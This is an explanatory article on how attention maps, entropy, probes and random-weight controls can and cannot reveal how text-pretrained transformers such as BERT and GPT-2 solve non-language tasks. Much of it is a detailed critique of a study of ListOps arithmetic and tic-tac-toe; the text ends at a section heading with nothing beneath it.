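# Attention weights and hidden states of text-pretrained language models on non-language tasks

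## What attention weights and hidden states are, and how non-language data enters the model

A *text-pretrained model* is a transformer first trained to predict words in text. Common examples are Google's BERT, OpenAI's GPT-2 and Meta's Llama family. A *non-language task* is one whose input and answer are not natural-language sentences. Researchers have applied text-pretrained models to inputs such as nested arithmetic, game boards, graphs, sensor readings, images and robot joint angles.

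Researchers use such tasks to study what happens inside a model because the correct procedure is often known. Ballout, Krumnack and colleagues (2023) chose arithmetic and tic-tac-toe for this reason in *Opening the Black Box*. Anyone can write down the steps of a correct solution to these tasks, which nobody can do for understanding a sentence or a picture. An analyst can then compare those steps with two kinds of values inside the model. Attention weights measure how much each position in the input takes from every other position, and hidden states are the vectors that the model computes for each position. Both are easy to obtain, and Hugging Face's *BERTology* documentation page describes how its library returns them for BERT and GPT-2. It is harder to tell what they show about the solution, which depends on how the model produces them.

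### Inside a transformer layer

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced the transformer as a translation model in *Attention Is All You Need*. A transformer processes a sequence of *tokens*, which are units of input such as word pieces, digits, image patches or time steps. The base sizes of BERT and GPT-2 turn each token into a vector of 768 numbers, called its embedding, add a second vector that encodes the token's position, and pass the result through 12 layers. The vector that a layer outputs for a token position is that position's *hidden state* at that layer.

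A layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions. A small feed-forward network, or MLP, then transforms each position on its own. Each part adds its output to the vector that came in and does not replace it. Leaving out the normalisation steps, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write layer ℓ as

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

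A hidden state in layer 10 is therefore the original embedding plus everything that twenty components have added to it. By then, the vector at the position of a digit 8 contains more than the digit's embedding. It may also carry information about the brackets around it, the neighbouring numbers, or a partial result. So a large attention weight on that position in a late layer shows that the model uses information from the position, but not which information it uses.

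Attention runs in parallel units called heads. For every position, a head multiplies the hidden state by three learned matrices and so obtains a query, a key and a value, each a shorter vector. The score of position *i* for position *j* is the dot product of *i*'s query with *j*'s key, divided by the square root of the vectors' length *d<sub>k</sub>*. A softmax function turns the scores into *attention weights*:

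$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k}\right)}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} \exp\left(q_i \cdot k_l / \sqrt{d_k}\right)}$$

Suppose a position has scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three tokens. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, and dividing each by this sum gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The weights for each query position always lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. Raising a token's score by one point multiplies its weight relative to the others by 2.72.

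The divisor has a large effect on the weights. Vaswani and colleagues point out that if the entries of queries and keys are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance *d<sub>k</sub>*, so vectors with more entries give larger scores. With their *d<sub>k</sub>* of 64, the scores in the example correspond to raw dot products of 16, 8 and 0. Without the division, the first token would take 99.97% of the weight. Several papers on attention maps, including Ballout and colleagues', omit the divisor when they print the formula.

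The head then adds up the value vectors of all positions, each multiplied by its weight, and a last matrix converts the sum into the head's contribution to the hidden state. Saying that a head "attends to" a token means only that the token's weight is large. The token may still contribute little information, because its value vector may be short. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that the value vectors of the first token in a sequence are much shorter than those of other tokens. For example, a weight of 0.9 on a value vector of length 0.1 contributes 0.09, less than the 0.2 from a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 2.

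An *attention map* is the table of all weights in one head or layer, usually drawn as a heatmap with one row per query position and one column per key position. A bright column marks a token that many positions attend to. In GPT-2, a position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so the part of the map above the diagonal is empty. BERT's attention runs in both directions. Base-size BERT has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers, so an input of 300 tokens yields 144 maps of 90,000 weights each, or nearly 13 million numbers. These are too many to read individually, so analysts average over heads, pick out a few maps, or reduce each map to a summary number.

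### Entropy and attention sinks

The commonest summary is *attention entropy*, which is low when a head concentrates on few tokens and high when it spreads evenly. For one row of the map it is

$$H_i = -\sum_{j} \alpha_{ij} \ln \alpha_{ij}$$

and its unit, with natural logarithms, is the nat. Take four tokens with weights 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The first contributes 0.25 and the other three 0.23 each, which makes 0.94 nats. Even attention over four tokens gives ln 4, or 1.39, the maximum. Since the maximum is ln *n*, it grows with the input, and entropies from sequences of different lengths do not compare directly. The exponential is easier to picture: 0.94 nats is as concentrated as even attention over about 2.6 tokens. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, measured 3.89 nats for one special token in BERT's last layer, on text segments of up to 128 tokens.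 That equals even attention over about 49 of them.

Low entropy in a head's attention weights may reflect an attention sink rather than specialisation. An *attention sink* is a token, often the first or a separator, that receives much attention whatever the content. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, relay the widely discussed explanation that a head's weights must add up to 1 even when no token is relevant, so the surplus gathers on a token that carries little information. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that sinks are also useful, because weight placed on the first token keeps the vectors of the other tokens from blending too much.

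BERT's input starts with a classification token and has a separator token after each passage. Clark and colleagues found that in layers 6 to 10, over half of the attention went to the two separators, which would have received about 1/64 if attention were spread evenly. Their gradient measurements indicated that shifting this attention would hardly change BERT's output, so they interpreted it as a "no-op", a way for a head to do nothing. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites a measurement by Qiu and colleagues that in a more recent model with 15 billion parameters, the first token received 46.7% of attention on average and 83% in one layer.

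Many studies hide sinks in their attention maps. Ballout and colleagues removed BERT's special tokens from their pictures and rescaled the remaining weights to add up to 1, which brings out faint patterns but also exaggerates them. If a head gives 0.90 to a separator and 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01 to three digits, the rescaled map shows 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a head that hardly draws on the digits appears to favour one of them. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020) cautions against drawing conclusions from such maps if the special tokens matter when the model runs. Su and colleagues list strong delimiters among the sinks of large language models, and non-language inputs such as a game board or an arithmetic expression are full of delimiters when written out as strings. A bright column on a bracket can therefore mean that the model tracks the nesting, or only that the bracket is a sink.

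### Probes and random-weight controls

A vector of 768 numbers is hard to visualize, so researchers study hidden states by training classifiers on them. A *linear probe* is a linear classifier that predicts a property, such as whether a certain square of a board is empty, from a model's hidden states while the model stays unchanged. The name goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). If the probe does well on examples it has not seen, the hidden states contain the property in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

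In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) asks what a probe's score of, say, 87.8 should be compared with. One answer is a *random-weight control*, which runs the same analysis on an untrained model with the same architecture. Belinkov reports that studies using this control found that a probe can decode a good deal of information even from random features. An untrained network scrambles its input but does not erase it, and a classifier can undo some of the scrambling.

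Recent studies using models with random weights as a control have had mixed results. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) extracted features from models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters and automatically scored how interpretable the features were. Models with randomised weights scored similarly to trained ones. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) used a different procedure to test for 175 readable features. None reached the threshold in untrained versions of two models, and 11 did in a third. Passing the control on one measure is therefore little evidence of passing it on another, so each new kind of map or probe needs its own control.

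"Untrained" also needs a definition, because some baselines keep part of the pretrained model. Clark and colleagues kept BERT's pretrained word and position embeddings in their baseline and randomised the other weights. On a task with digits, such a baseline still contains whatever text training put into the embeddings of "7" and "8", so it will look stronger than a fully random one. Comparing the pretrained model with this baseline shows only what the pretrained layers add. Measuring the effect of pretraining as a whole requires a fully random model.

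### Three ways of applying the model

There are three common ways to give a text-pretrained model non-language data, and they differ in how much further training the model gets.

The simplest method is to serialise the data and prompt the model with it. *Serialisation* means writing the data as a string of text tokens, so a graph becomes a list of its edges and a temperature series becomes a row of numerals. The analyst puts a question after the string and reads the model's answer, without changing any weights. Any pattern in the attention maps therefore comes from the model's earlier training and the format of the prompt. The format can affect these patterns a lot. For example, if a tic-tac-toe board is written row by row with a bar between rows, the square to the right is one token away but the square below is four tokens away. A numeral may also break into several tokens, and the analyst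 has to decide how to combine them. Clark and colleagues had the same problem with split words, and they summed the attention to the pieces and averaged the attention from them, so that the attention from each word still totalled 1.

A second way is to fine-tune all the weights by continuing training on examples of the new task. Ballout and colleagues did this with BERT, which has roughly 109 million weights, on serialised tic-tac-toe boards and on ListOps, a task of nested list operations such as maximum and minimum. The attention maps of such a model are evidence about how the fine-tuned model handles the task, but poor evidence about text pretraining, because fine-tuning could have produced the same pattern from any starting point. To attribute the pattern to pretraining, one would need to train a model of the same architecture from random weights on the same examples and find that the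 pattern was missing, weaker or slower to appear.

The third way is to *freeze* the body of the model, which leaves its weights unchanged while other parts learn. In *Pretrained Transformers As Universal Computation Engines*, Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021) kept GPT-2's attention and feed-forward weights as text training had left them. They trained a new input layer and a new output layer, and adjusted the position vectors and the scale and shift of the normalisation steps. For small colour images, the weights they trained came to about 0.086% of the model's 124 million. The new input layer replaces the vocabulary, so the data need not be converted to text. An image enters as 64 patches, and a protein as a chain of amino acids.

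Here information can pass between positions only through attention weights that the frozen matrices compute, so these weights are tied much more closely to pretraining than they are after full fine-tuning. But an attention map from a frozen GPT-2 also depends on the new training, because queries and keys are products of the frozen matrices and the incoming vectors, and the new input layer has learned to supply vectors that suit the task. Lu and colleagues also ran the natural comparison, a frozen body with random weights and the same trainable parts around it.

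### How far from language the data lies

Whether a task counts as "non-language" is a matter of degree. Any large body of text contains years, prices and page numbers, and much web text contains program code, so a pretrained model's digit embeddings already reflect how people write numbers. Rows of crosses, noughts and dashes are rarer, though each symbol appears in pretraining text. Pixel patches and joint angles have no counterpart in that text when they enter as raw numbers through a new input layer, but a joint angle written out as "0.73" is a numeral again. Success on arithmetic may therefore draw on what the model learned about numbers from text, which cannot explain success on image patches.

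*BERTology Meets Biology* (Vig, Madani and colleagues, 2020) examines models trained from scratch on protein sequences. Studies of such models, or of models trained from scratch on game moves, show what a transformer learns from the kind of data it was trained on, not what it carries over from text.

### Four questions about a signal

When an analyst finds a pattern in a text-pretrained model applied to a non-language task, four questions about the pattern are worth separating, because a yes to one does not imply a yes to another.

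An attention heatmap may show the answer as a bright column that a person can read. This is weak evidence if the analyst already knows the answer and has 144 heads to choose from. If each head attended to one of ten digits at random, about 14 heads would attend to the correct one. To be convincing, the pattern has to recur in the same head or layer across many inputs that the analyst did not pick.

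A probe is a classifier that tries to decode the answer to a task from a model's attention weights or hidden states. Researchers measure its accuracy on new examples and compare it with a baseline, rather than judging a heatmap by eye. A probe can also find information that no heatmap would show.

To tell whether a pattern in the model's attention weights or hidden states depends on text pretraining, researchers need to compare the model with one that has random weights, one trained from scratch, or one pretrained on something else.

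A probe can find information that the model does not use, which Belinkov calls a main limitation of probing. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) summarises work from 2021 which concluded that probing accuracy does not correlate with a property's importance to the task. Testing whether the model uses the information requires an *intervention*, which means changing or removing an internal component or value and measuring the effect on the output.

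The answers can differ widely, as an invented example shows. A frozen text-pretrained model with a new input layer receives 24 hourly temperatures, all above zero, and must classify whether the warmest hour fell before or after noon. The attention map of one first-layer head consistently has a bright column at the warmest hour, so a person can read the answer from the map. A classifier given only this head's weights is right on 97% of new days.

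The analyst then replaces the frozen body's weights with random ones, and bright columns appear at the warmest hour again, so the pattern doesn't depend on pretraining on text. Suppose the input layer turns a reading *x* into *x* times some fixed vector. Ignoring normalisation and position, the score between hours *i* and *j* is then *c·x<sub>i</sub>·x<sub>j</sub>*, where the number *c* depends on the head's matrices. Whenever *c* is positive, the warmest hour gets the largest weight in every row, and with random matrices *c* is positive in about half of all heads.

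Finally, the analyst forces the original head to spread its attention evenly, and none of the answers change. In the training data, days with a morning peak happened to start warm, and the model had learned to use only the midnight reading. Swapping the midnight readings of a warm-start day and a cold-start day reverses both answers, while the bright column stays at the warmest hour.

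## Reading attention maps in a model fine-tuned on arithmetic and tic-tac-toe

Ballout and colleagues fine-tuned base-size BERT on nested arithmetic and tic-tac-toe and examined its attention maps layer by layer, in an early direct attempt to read a solution procedure from such maps on non-language tasks. They concluded that BERT works through nested arithmetic in roughly the order a person would. The printed examples mostly fit that description. It is much less certain that BERT gets its answers through these attention patterns, and the study's own numbers are consistent with other explanations.

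### A task with one sensible order of work

The arithmetic task comes from *ListOps* (Nangia and Bowman, 2018). Each expression is an operator followed by a list of items, which can be digits or other expressions. The operators are maximum, minimum, median, and sum modulo 10. Ballout and colleagues give the example `SUM(MIN(0, 1, MED(5, 2, 1), 4), 1, 2, MAX(1, 5, 4))`, which ListOps writes with square brackets. The median of 5, 2 and 1 is 2, the minimum of 0, 1, 2 and 4 is 0, and the maximum of 1, 5 and 4 is 5. The answer is therefore 0 + 1 + 2 + 5 = 8. Every answer is a single digit, so the task has ten classes.

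Nangia and Bowman wanted to know whether a network could work out the nesting by itself. They knew of no reasonably effective strategy that differed much from solving the inner lists first. An analyst therefore knows which digits a correct solver still needs at each stage, which makes ListOps well suited to reading attention maps.

A model can get a middling score without that procedure. Nangia and Bowman gave a TreeLSTM the correct nesting, and it reached 98.7%. An ordinary LSTM, which reads from left to right and has no tree built in, reached 74.4%, which they counted as a failure. Two networks that had to find their own tree scored 64.8% and 61.0%. In its best run, the better of these two produced trees that overlapped substantially with the correct ones (an F1 score of 71.1 out of 100), yet it scored almost ten points below the LSTM. *Ordered Memory* (2019) later reported 99.9% with a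 model that recovered the correct tree every time, so the task is solvable.

Ballout and colleagues took a longer variant of the task from *Long Range Arena* (2020), a benchmark for transformers on long inputs. The benchmark's expressions run to about 2,000 tokens, but they limited theirs to between 200 and 400. They trained BERT on 98,000 expressions and tested it on 2,000, and it got 61.6% right. *HGRN2* (2024) lists 38.4% for a standard transformer on the full-length benchmark and 63.1% for the best model in its table. BERT's test was easier because the expressions were shorter, so its 23-point lead over the standard transformer does not measure how much text pretraining helps.

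BERT could not learn the modular sum, so Ballout and colleagues built an easier version of the task that replaces the sum and the median with FIRST and LAST, which pick the first or last item of a list. BERT scored 95.1% on it. The replacement also makes the maps readable. With MAX, MIN, FIRST and LAST, the answer is always a digit in the expression, so a bright column can mark it. In the SUM example above, the answer is 8 and the expression contains no 8, so no column could mark the answer even if the model solved the problem correctly.

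### From neighbours to answers in twelve layers

Ballout and colleagues illustrate the stages with `MAX(2, 3, MIN(1, 5, 6, 1, 2), 1, FIRST(1, 4, 2), 8)`. Both inner lists evaluate to 1, so the answer is the maximum of 2, 3, 1, 1, 1 and 8.

In layers 1 to 4, tokens attend to their neighbours regardless of list boundaries. The authors suspect that BERT is locating each token in the sequence at this stage. In layers 5 and 6, digits mostly attend to the operator of their own list. All five digits under MIN attend to MIN, and all three under FIRST attend to FIRST, but in the outer list, the 2 attends to MAX and the 3 does not. From layer 7 onwards, most of the attention in most layers goes to the 8, so a reader could identify the model's answer from the map alone.

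Layer 10 has a more specific pattern, in which the most attended tokens are the answers to the inner lists. For example, `FIRST(2, 3, MAX(1, 5, 6, 1, 2), 0, MIN(1, 0, 2))` reduces to `FIRST(2, 3, 6, 0, 0)`, and those digits receive the most attention. The 2, which is the correct answer, receives more than the others. In another expression, the pattern holds except for one missing 0.

The attention maps are clearest for a longer expression, which returns the last item of a list containing four single digits followed by four inner lists of five digits each. The inner lists are `MAX(3, 9, 1, 1, 7)`, a MIN whose smallest digit is 0, a MAX whose largest digit is 8, and `MIN(1, 0, 2, 3, 5)`, so the answer is 0. The heatmap for layer 6 contains five blocks, one for each operator, with a bright line at the operator. In layer 10, the 9, the 0 and the 8 stand out in the first three inner lists, but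 the 0 in the last list, which is the answer, gets the most attention overall. In layer 12, that 0 is still bright, but so are the 2 and the 3 beside it, which don't affect the answer. Ballout and colleagues call this noise.

When the digits under MIN attend to MIN, the map shows a bright column on the operator. Information moves from the operator's position into each digit's vector, not the other way, though the direction is easy to misread. Layer 6 can therefore record in each digit's vector which operation applies to it. Some other component has to compare the five digits and pick the smallest, and the pattern in layer 6 does not show which component that is.

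The paper describes the layer-10 pattern as common but not universal, and gives no count over the test expressions. Clark and colleagues had already made such a count for grammatical relations in BERT. They took the other word that a head attends to most from a given word as the head's prediction, and compared its accuracy with that of a simple rule based on distance. One head found the noun that a determiner such as "the" belongs to in 94.3% of cases, against 51.7% for the rule. For nouns that modify other nouns, the best head reached 70.4% and the rule 70.2%, so the head's high accuracy is weak evidence that it tracks that relation.

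The printed ListOps examples need a comparison of this kind, because simple rules pick out the answer in some of them. In the MAX expression, the answer, 8, is also the largest digit in the expression. In the FIRST expression, the answer, 2, comes directly after the outer operator, which itself draws much attention in the late layers. A sharper test would change one token at a time. For example, replacing the outer MAX with MIN changes the answer from 8 to 1. If attention follows the answer, the bright column should no longer be at the 8, whereas a head that merely favours large digits would still attend to it.

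The correct answer to the FIRST expression is 2 whatever the inner lists contain, so a person could stop reading at the 2. The 6 and the zeros cannot affect that answer, yet they are among the brightest tokens. Ballout and colleagues take this as a sign that BERT simplifies the inner lists before solving the outer one. It may well do so, but in that case a bright column does not mean that the answer depends on the token. Researchers have disputed since 2019 whether attention weights explain a model's output at all.

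Ballout and colleagues also show these stages only for shallow expressions. The inner lists in all three expressions above contain only digits, so one round of simplification leaves a flat list. The SUM example needs two rounds before the final sum, because the median must be known before the minimum. If layer 10 holds the answers to the inner lists, some earlier layer must hold the answers to the lists inside those, but the paper does not identify one. The pictured expressions are also much shorter than the training data. The MAX expression has 21 tokens and the LAST expression 39, counting each bracket, operator and digit as one token, while expressions in the main training set have at least 200.

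Part of the sequence was probably in BERT before it saw any arithmetic. Clark and colleagues found that, on ordinary English text, four heads put more than half of their attention on the previous token and five put more than half on the next token. These heads were mostly in the early layers, so the neighbour stage in layers 1 to 4 looks like a carryover from text pretraining. The focus on sub-answers more likely comes from fine-tuning, but this doesn't show that text pretraining was necessary. Ballout and colleagues report no attention map from a model trained on ListOps from random weights, although Lu and colleagues had compared a frozen GPT-2 with a randomly initialised one on tasks that included ListOps.

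Work on Othello suggests that the pretrained model could do worse in such a comparison. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models to predict legal moves, once from their text-pretrained weights and once without them. On the full set of championship games, GPT-2 proposed illegal moves 13.6% of the time with pretraining and 5.6% without it. Mistral was an exception, proposing slightly fewer illegal moves with pretraining (3.3%) than without it (4.2%).

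### Entropy and the similarity of hidden states

To check their reading of the attention maps, Ballout and colleagues measured the entropy of each head's attention and averaged it by layer. Layer 6 had the lowest average for both of the short expressions they analysed, and layer 10 was also low. For a long expression from the validation data, layers 6, 10 and 11 had the lowest values. They interpret the low entropy as a sign that layer 6 specialises in finding the lists and layer 10 in choosing the sub-answers. They attribute the broader attention in the last layer to the combining of all tokens into a final answer.

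A similar profile could exist without any arithmetic. On ordinary text, BERT already concentrates on separators in layers 6 to 10 and attends broadly from the classification token in the last layer. Clark and colleagues also found that some heads in the lower layers spread their attention widely, typically giving at most 10% to any one word. If the ListOps entropies include the special tokens, low values in layers 6 to 10 may reflect attention to separators rather than to operators or sub-answers. Plotting BERT's attention entropy on the same expressions before fine-tuning would show how much of the profile is new. Even then, entropy would not show where the attention goes. A head that puts 90% of its weight on the wrong digit has the same entropy as one that puts 90% on the right digit, if the remaining weight is spread the same way.

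For the hidden states, Ballout and colleagues computed a similarity matrix. They stacked the vectors of all tokens in a layer as the rows of a matrix *H* and multiplied it by its transpose:

$$S = HH^{\top}, \qquad S_{ij} = h_i \cdot h_j = \lVert h_i\rVert\,\lVert h_j\rVert\cos\theta_{ij}$$

Each entry is the dot product of two tokens' hidden states, and *θ<sub>ij</sub>* is the angle between those states. In layer 1, all the digits had similar hidden states, which the authors attribute to BERT's pretrained embeddings. In layer 12, the tokens that matter for the last step had similar hidden states. For `MAX(3, MIN(0, 5, 3, 4, 5), MIN(1, 8, 6, 4, 5), 5, 9)`, these were the digits of the reduced list `MAX(3, 0, 1, 5, 9)` and the inner operators.

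As the right-hand side of the formula shows, an entry can be large because two vectors point the same way or because they are long. Two vectors of length 10 with a cosine of 0.3 have a dot product of 30. Two vectors of length 3 with a cosine of 0.9 point in much more similar directions, but their dot product is only 8.1. A group of tokens may therefore stand out in *S* because their vectors are long. BERT normalises every vector at the end of each layer, which limits the differences in length but does not remove them, because the normalisation includes a learned scale for each coordinate. Dividing each entry by the lengths of its two vectors gives the cosine, which does not depend on length.

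Layer 12 is also an awkward choice because a BERT classifier normally reads only one vector from the last layer, the one at the classification token. If Ballout and colleagues used this standard arrangement, the digits' vectors in layer 12 cannot affect the prediction, because no later layer can pass their information on. The similarity between those vectors could still reflect computation in earlier layers. Under the same arrangement, only the classification token's row of the layer-12 attention map affects the prediction, and the published pictures hide the special tokens, including that one. The extra bright digits that Ballout and colleagues call noise may therefore appear in rows that have no effect on the answer.

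### Predictions drawn from the maps

Ballout and colleagues also used the maps to motivate two experiments. The maps of layer 10 looked cleaner than those of layer 12, so they tested whether layer 10 would be the better choice when only one layer is trained. BERT also seemed to follow a procedure, so they expected a model trained on short expressions to handle longer ones. The table gives the accuracies for both experiments.

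| Weights trained | Training length (tokens) | Test length (tokens) | Easier version | ListOps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 200–400 | 200–400 | 95.1% | 61.6% |
| Layer 10 only | 200–400 | 200–400 | 86.1% | 54.5% |
| Layer 12 only | 200–400 | 200–400 | 80.8% | 52.8% |
| All | 20–50 | 20–50 | 99.9% | 68.0% |
| All | 20–50 | 50–200 | 76.1% | 47.2% |
| All | 20–50 | 200–400 | 52.5% | 30.1% |

In the one-layer runs, the normalisation weights of all layers also stayed trainable, but the number of trained weights still fell from about 109 million to 7 million. Layer 10 beat layer 12 by 5.3 points on the easier version and by 1.7 points on ListOps.

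The smaller lead may be due to chance. With 2,000 test expressions, the difference between two scores near 54% has a standard error of about 1.6 points from sampling alone. Accuracy also varies between training runs, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points when Nangia and Bowman trained their LSTM four times. If the test set for the easier version was the same size, the lead there is more than four standard errors, so sampling is unlikely to explain it.

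A real advantage for layer 10 would not show that its clean maps were the reason. Training layer 10 changes the vectors at every position, and layers 11 and 12 can then transform and combine them. Only the classifier follows layer 12. If the classifier reads the classification token alone, training layer 12 can only change what that token gathers in a single step from vectors prepared by the nearly frozen layers below. Nested lists need several steps in sequence, so training layer 10 has an advantage on them whatever the attention maps look like.

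Ballout and colleagues compared only two layers, and their result is compatible with both explanations. Training layers 8, 9 and 11 separately would help to distinguish them. If the maps are a good guide, accuracy should peak at layer 10. If later processing matters most, layers 8 and 9 should do at least about as well as layer 10, and layer 11 should fall between 10 and 12.

The results on longer expressions are harder to reconcile with the claim that BERT follows a general procedure. On the easier version, the model trained on 20 to 50 tokens was almost perfect at that length, but its accuracy fell to 76.1% at 50 to 200 tokens and 52.5% at 200 to 400. A model trained on the longest expressions scored 95.1% at 200 to 400 tokens. Some decline is natural because longer expressions contain more operations that can go wrong, but the actual decline is far steeper than a constant error rate per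 operation would produce. If accuracy were 99.9% at 35 tokens and the number of operations grew in proportion to length, a constant error rate would give 99.6% at 125 tokens and 99.1% at 300.

The decline does not prove that BERT has no procedure either. BERT adds a learned vector for each position in the input, and fine-tuning on inputs of at most 50 tokens never adjusts the vectors for later positions, so a sound procedure could still fail on longer inputs. Longer expressions may also nest more deeply. Ballout and colleagues varied only the number of tokens, so their results do not separate the effects of length and depth. *Assessing the Emergent Symbolic Reasoning Abilities of Llama Large Language Models* (2024) controlled the number of operands and the levels of nesting separately in tests of Llama models on ListOps formulas.

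They regard the scores on long expressions as satisfactory because the scores are well above a chance level of 10%. That figure is right for blind guessing if all ten answers are equally common. Nangia and Bowman describe their original dataset as balanced, but MAX and MIN tend to produce extreme answers. The largest of five random digits is a 9 in 41% of cases (1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>), and the smallest is a 0 equally often. If the four operators of the easier version are equally common in the outer position and each outer list holds five random digits, a model that reads only the outer operator could be right 25% of the time by answering 9 for MAX, 0 for MIN and any fixed digit for the other two. With ten digits per list, it would be right 38% of the time.

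The 52.5% on the easier version is still above both of these figures, but by much less than it is above 10%. MAX and MIN also make up half of the operators in ListOps, so unless Ballout and colleagues balanced the answers, the 30.1% on ListOps may be no better than guessing from the outer operator.

### Rows show in the map, but columns do not

For tic-tac-toe, BERT received the board as a string, row by row with a bar between rows, and identified the winner correctly every time. The attention map highlighted the winning squares when the winner had filled a row, but not when the winner had filled a column or a diagonal. In those cases, the tokens with the most attention still mostly belonged to the winning player. Ballout and colleagues suggest that flattening the board makes vertical and diagonal patterns hard to recognise for a model pretrained on one-dimensional text. They also acknowledge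 that the relevant attention may be present but not visible in the maps.

BERT's perfect score supports the second suggestion, since a model that could not recognise columns would get some of these games wrong. No head has to concentrate on the winning squares. If the classification token attends evenly to all nine squares, the combined vector can still contain the whole board, because each square's vector encodes a symbol and a position. The feed-forward network that follows can then detect three crosses in squares 1, 4 and 7, so the model can answer correctly even though the attention map is a uniform grey.

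The rows visible in the attention map may not show how the model finds the winner either. BERT has heads that attend to adjacent tokens before any fine-tuning, and flattening the board keeps the squares of a row adjacent but separates those of a column. These heads would make a filled row visible in the map, but not a filled column, whether or not the model uses them to find the winner. The model may also have memorised positions, since tic-tac-toe has only 5,478 legal ones (Nagar and Tan, 2026, *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*) and only some contain a winning line.

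On larger grids, flattening does hurt performance. In *When 2D Tasks Meet 1D Serialization*, Lo, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 9 billion parameters to transpose matrices written as text (turning rows into columns). It got 92.7% of 12 × 12 matrices completely right but only 0.8% of 20 × 20 matrices. A closely related model that received the matrices as images still got 90.8% right at the larger size. When the researchers drew the flattened string as an image, accuracy was worse than with plain text, so the improvement came from the two-dimensional layout rather than the image format. A board of nine squares is evidently too small for flattening to affect BERT's answers.

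Nagar and Tan studied small Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 models (0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters) before and after reinforcement learning on choosing tic-tac-toe moves. They clustered the hidden states of the larger Qwen model and found groups of boards that shared a row, column or diagonal pattern. These groups were already present before the game training. The models read boards described in words, and the best model's accuracy dropped from 73% to 44% when the boards were drawn as character grids. The result therefore does not carry over directly to BERT, but it shows that a text-pretrained model's hidden states can contain line patterns.

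The line patterns were faint, however. Nagar and Tan used an F-statistic to measure how cleanly groups of boards separate. This statistic compares variation between groups with variation within them. In layer 12 of the trained model, the F-statistic was 39 for line patterns and 2,330 for the stage of the game.

They also tested whether a middle layer with prominent structure is where the model's move is determined. For 100 pairs of similar boards with different best moves, they ran the model on one board and replaced its hidden state at the answer position with the one from the other board. When they did this at layer 25 of 28, the model gave the other board's best move in 66 pairs, compared with 10 without the replacement. The same replacement at layers 13, 17 and 21 had no effect. Those middle layers may still do necessary computation at other positions, which the replacement did not change.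 But a clear pattern in a layer does not by itself show that the answer is determined there, and this applies to BERT's layer 10 as well.

### Mixed positions and short vectors

Two properties of the transformer make late attention maps harder to interpret, even with careful counts and controls. One is that the vector at each position comes to mix information from several tokens. Suppose a position keeps half of its vector in each layer and takes the other half from other positions. After nine layers, as it enters layer 10, only 0.5<sup>9</sup>, or about 0.2%, of the vector would come from its own token. If it kept 90% each time, the share would be 39%. The true mixture varies by position and can't be given as a single percentage, because the feed-forward networks also transform it.

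Attention from other positions to the bright 9 in `MAX(3, 9, 1, 1, 7)` may carry the digit itself, the fact that it is the result of its list, or the list's place in the expression. The model could equally well store the result at the list's operator or closing bracket. It would then solve the list correctly without producing the bright column that Ballout and colleagues looked for on the digit.

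Other studies look for partial results with methods that do not depend on position. *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models* (2025) uses prompts such as "2 + 3 * 3 =" to test whether the product 9 appears inside the model before the final 11. One of its methods, the logit lens, applies the model's output matrix to each layer's hidden states and lists the tokens that would rank highest if the model stopped there. The logit lens can reveal a number that is absent from the input, as the results of modular sums often are.

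*The Confidence Shortcut* (2026) requires a model to write out the partial results, a method it credits to later work by Ballout and colleagues. For `SUMMOD(MAX(MIN(2, 5), 7), MIN(3, 8))`, the target is 2730, with one digit for each operation and the final answer last. Researchers can then score every intermediate step across thousands of expressions. However, the model is a small transformer with no stated text pretraining, and training on the steps may teach it a procedure that it would not have learned from final answers alone.

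The other complication is that an attention weight leaves out the size of what it multiplies. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) proposed a remedy in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*. They write the output of a head at position *i* as

$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (xW^V + b^V)\,W^O$$

where *f*(*x<sub>j</sub>*) is the value vector of token *j* after the head's last matrix has converted it. In place of the weight *α<sub>ij</sub>*, they plot the length of the whole term, ‖*α<sub>ij</sub> f*(*x<sub>j</sub>*)‖, which measures how much token *j* actually adds to the sum.

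They applied this to base-size BERT on 992 passages from Wikipedia. Within a head, the standard deviation of the lengths of *f*(*x*) was on average 22% of their mean. In one head of layer 2, the lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66, so a weight of 0.05 on the longest vector gives a weighted length of 0.63, slightly more than the 0.58 from a weight of 0.6 on the shortest. On separators, large weights tended to go with short vectors, with a rank correlation of −0.69 between weight and length. Separators dominate many layers in a weight-based plot of the same data but contribute little in the norm-based plot.

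For tokens other than special tokens, commas and full stops, the correlation was only −0.06. On ordinary text, the weights of content words are therefore not systematically inflated, although individual vectors still differ in length. Frequent words tended to have shorter vectors, with a correlation of 0.75 between frequency rank and vector length. Brackets are among the most frequent tokens in a ListOps expression. If the same relation holds after fine-tuning, bright columns on brackets exaggerate their contribution, and the relative brightness of digits is more trustworthy. Ballout and colleagues plotted only weights, so it is unclear whether the sub-answers in layer 10 would stand out in a norm-based map.

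Norm-based maps can also mislead, because a norm measures a vector's length but not its direction. If three tokens contribute the vectors (3, 0), (−3, 0) and (0, 1), the first two cancel and the head's output is (0, 1). A norm-based map would still rank the third token lowest.

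## Comparing text-pretrained models with untrained and image-pretrained ones

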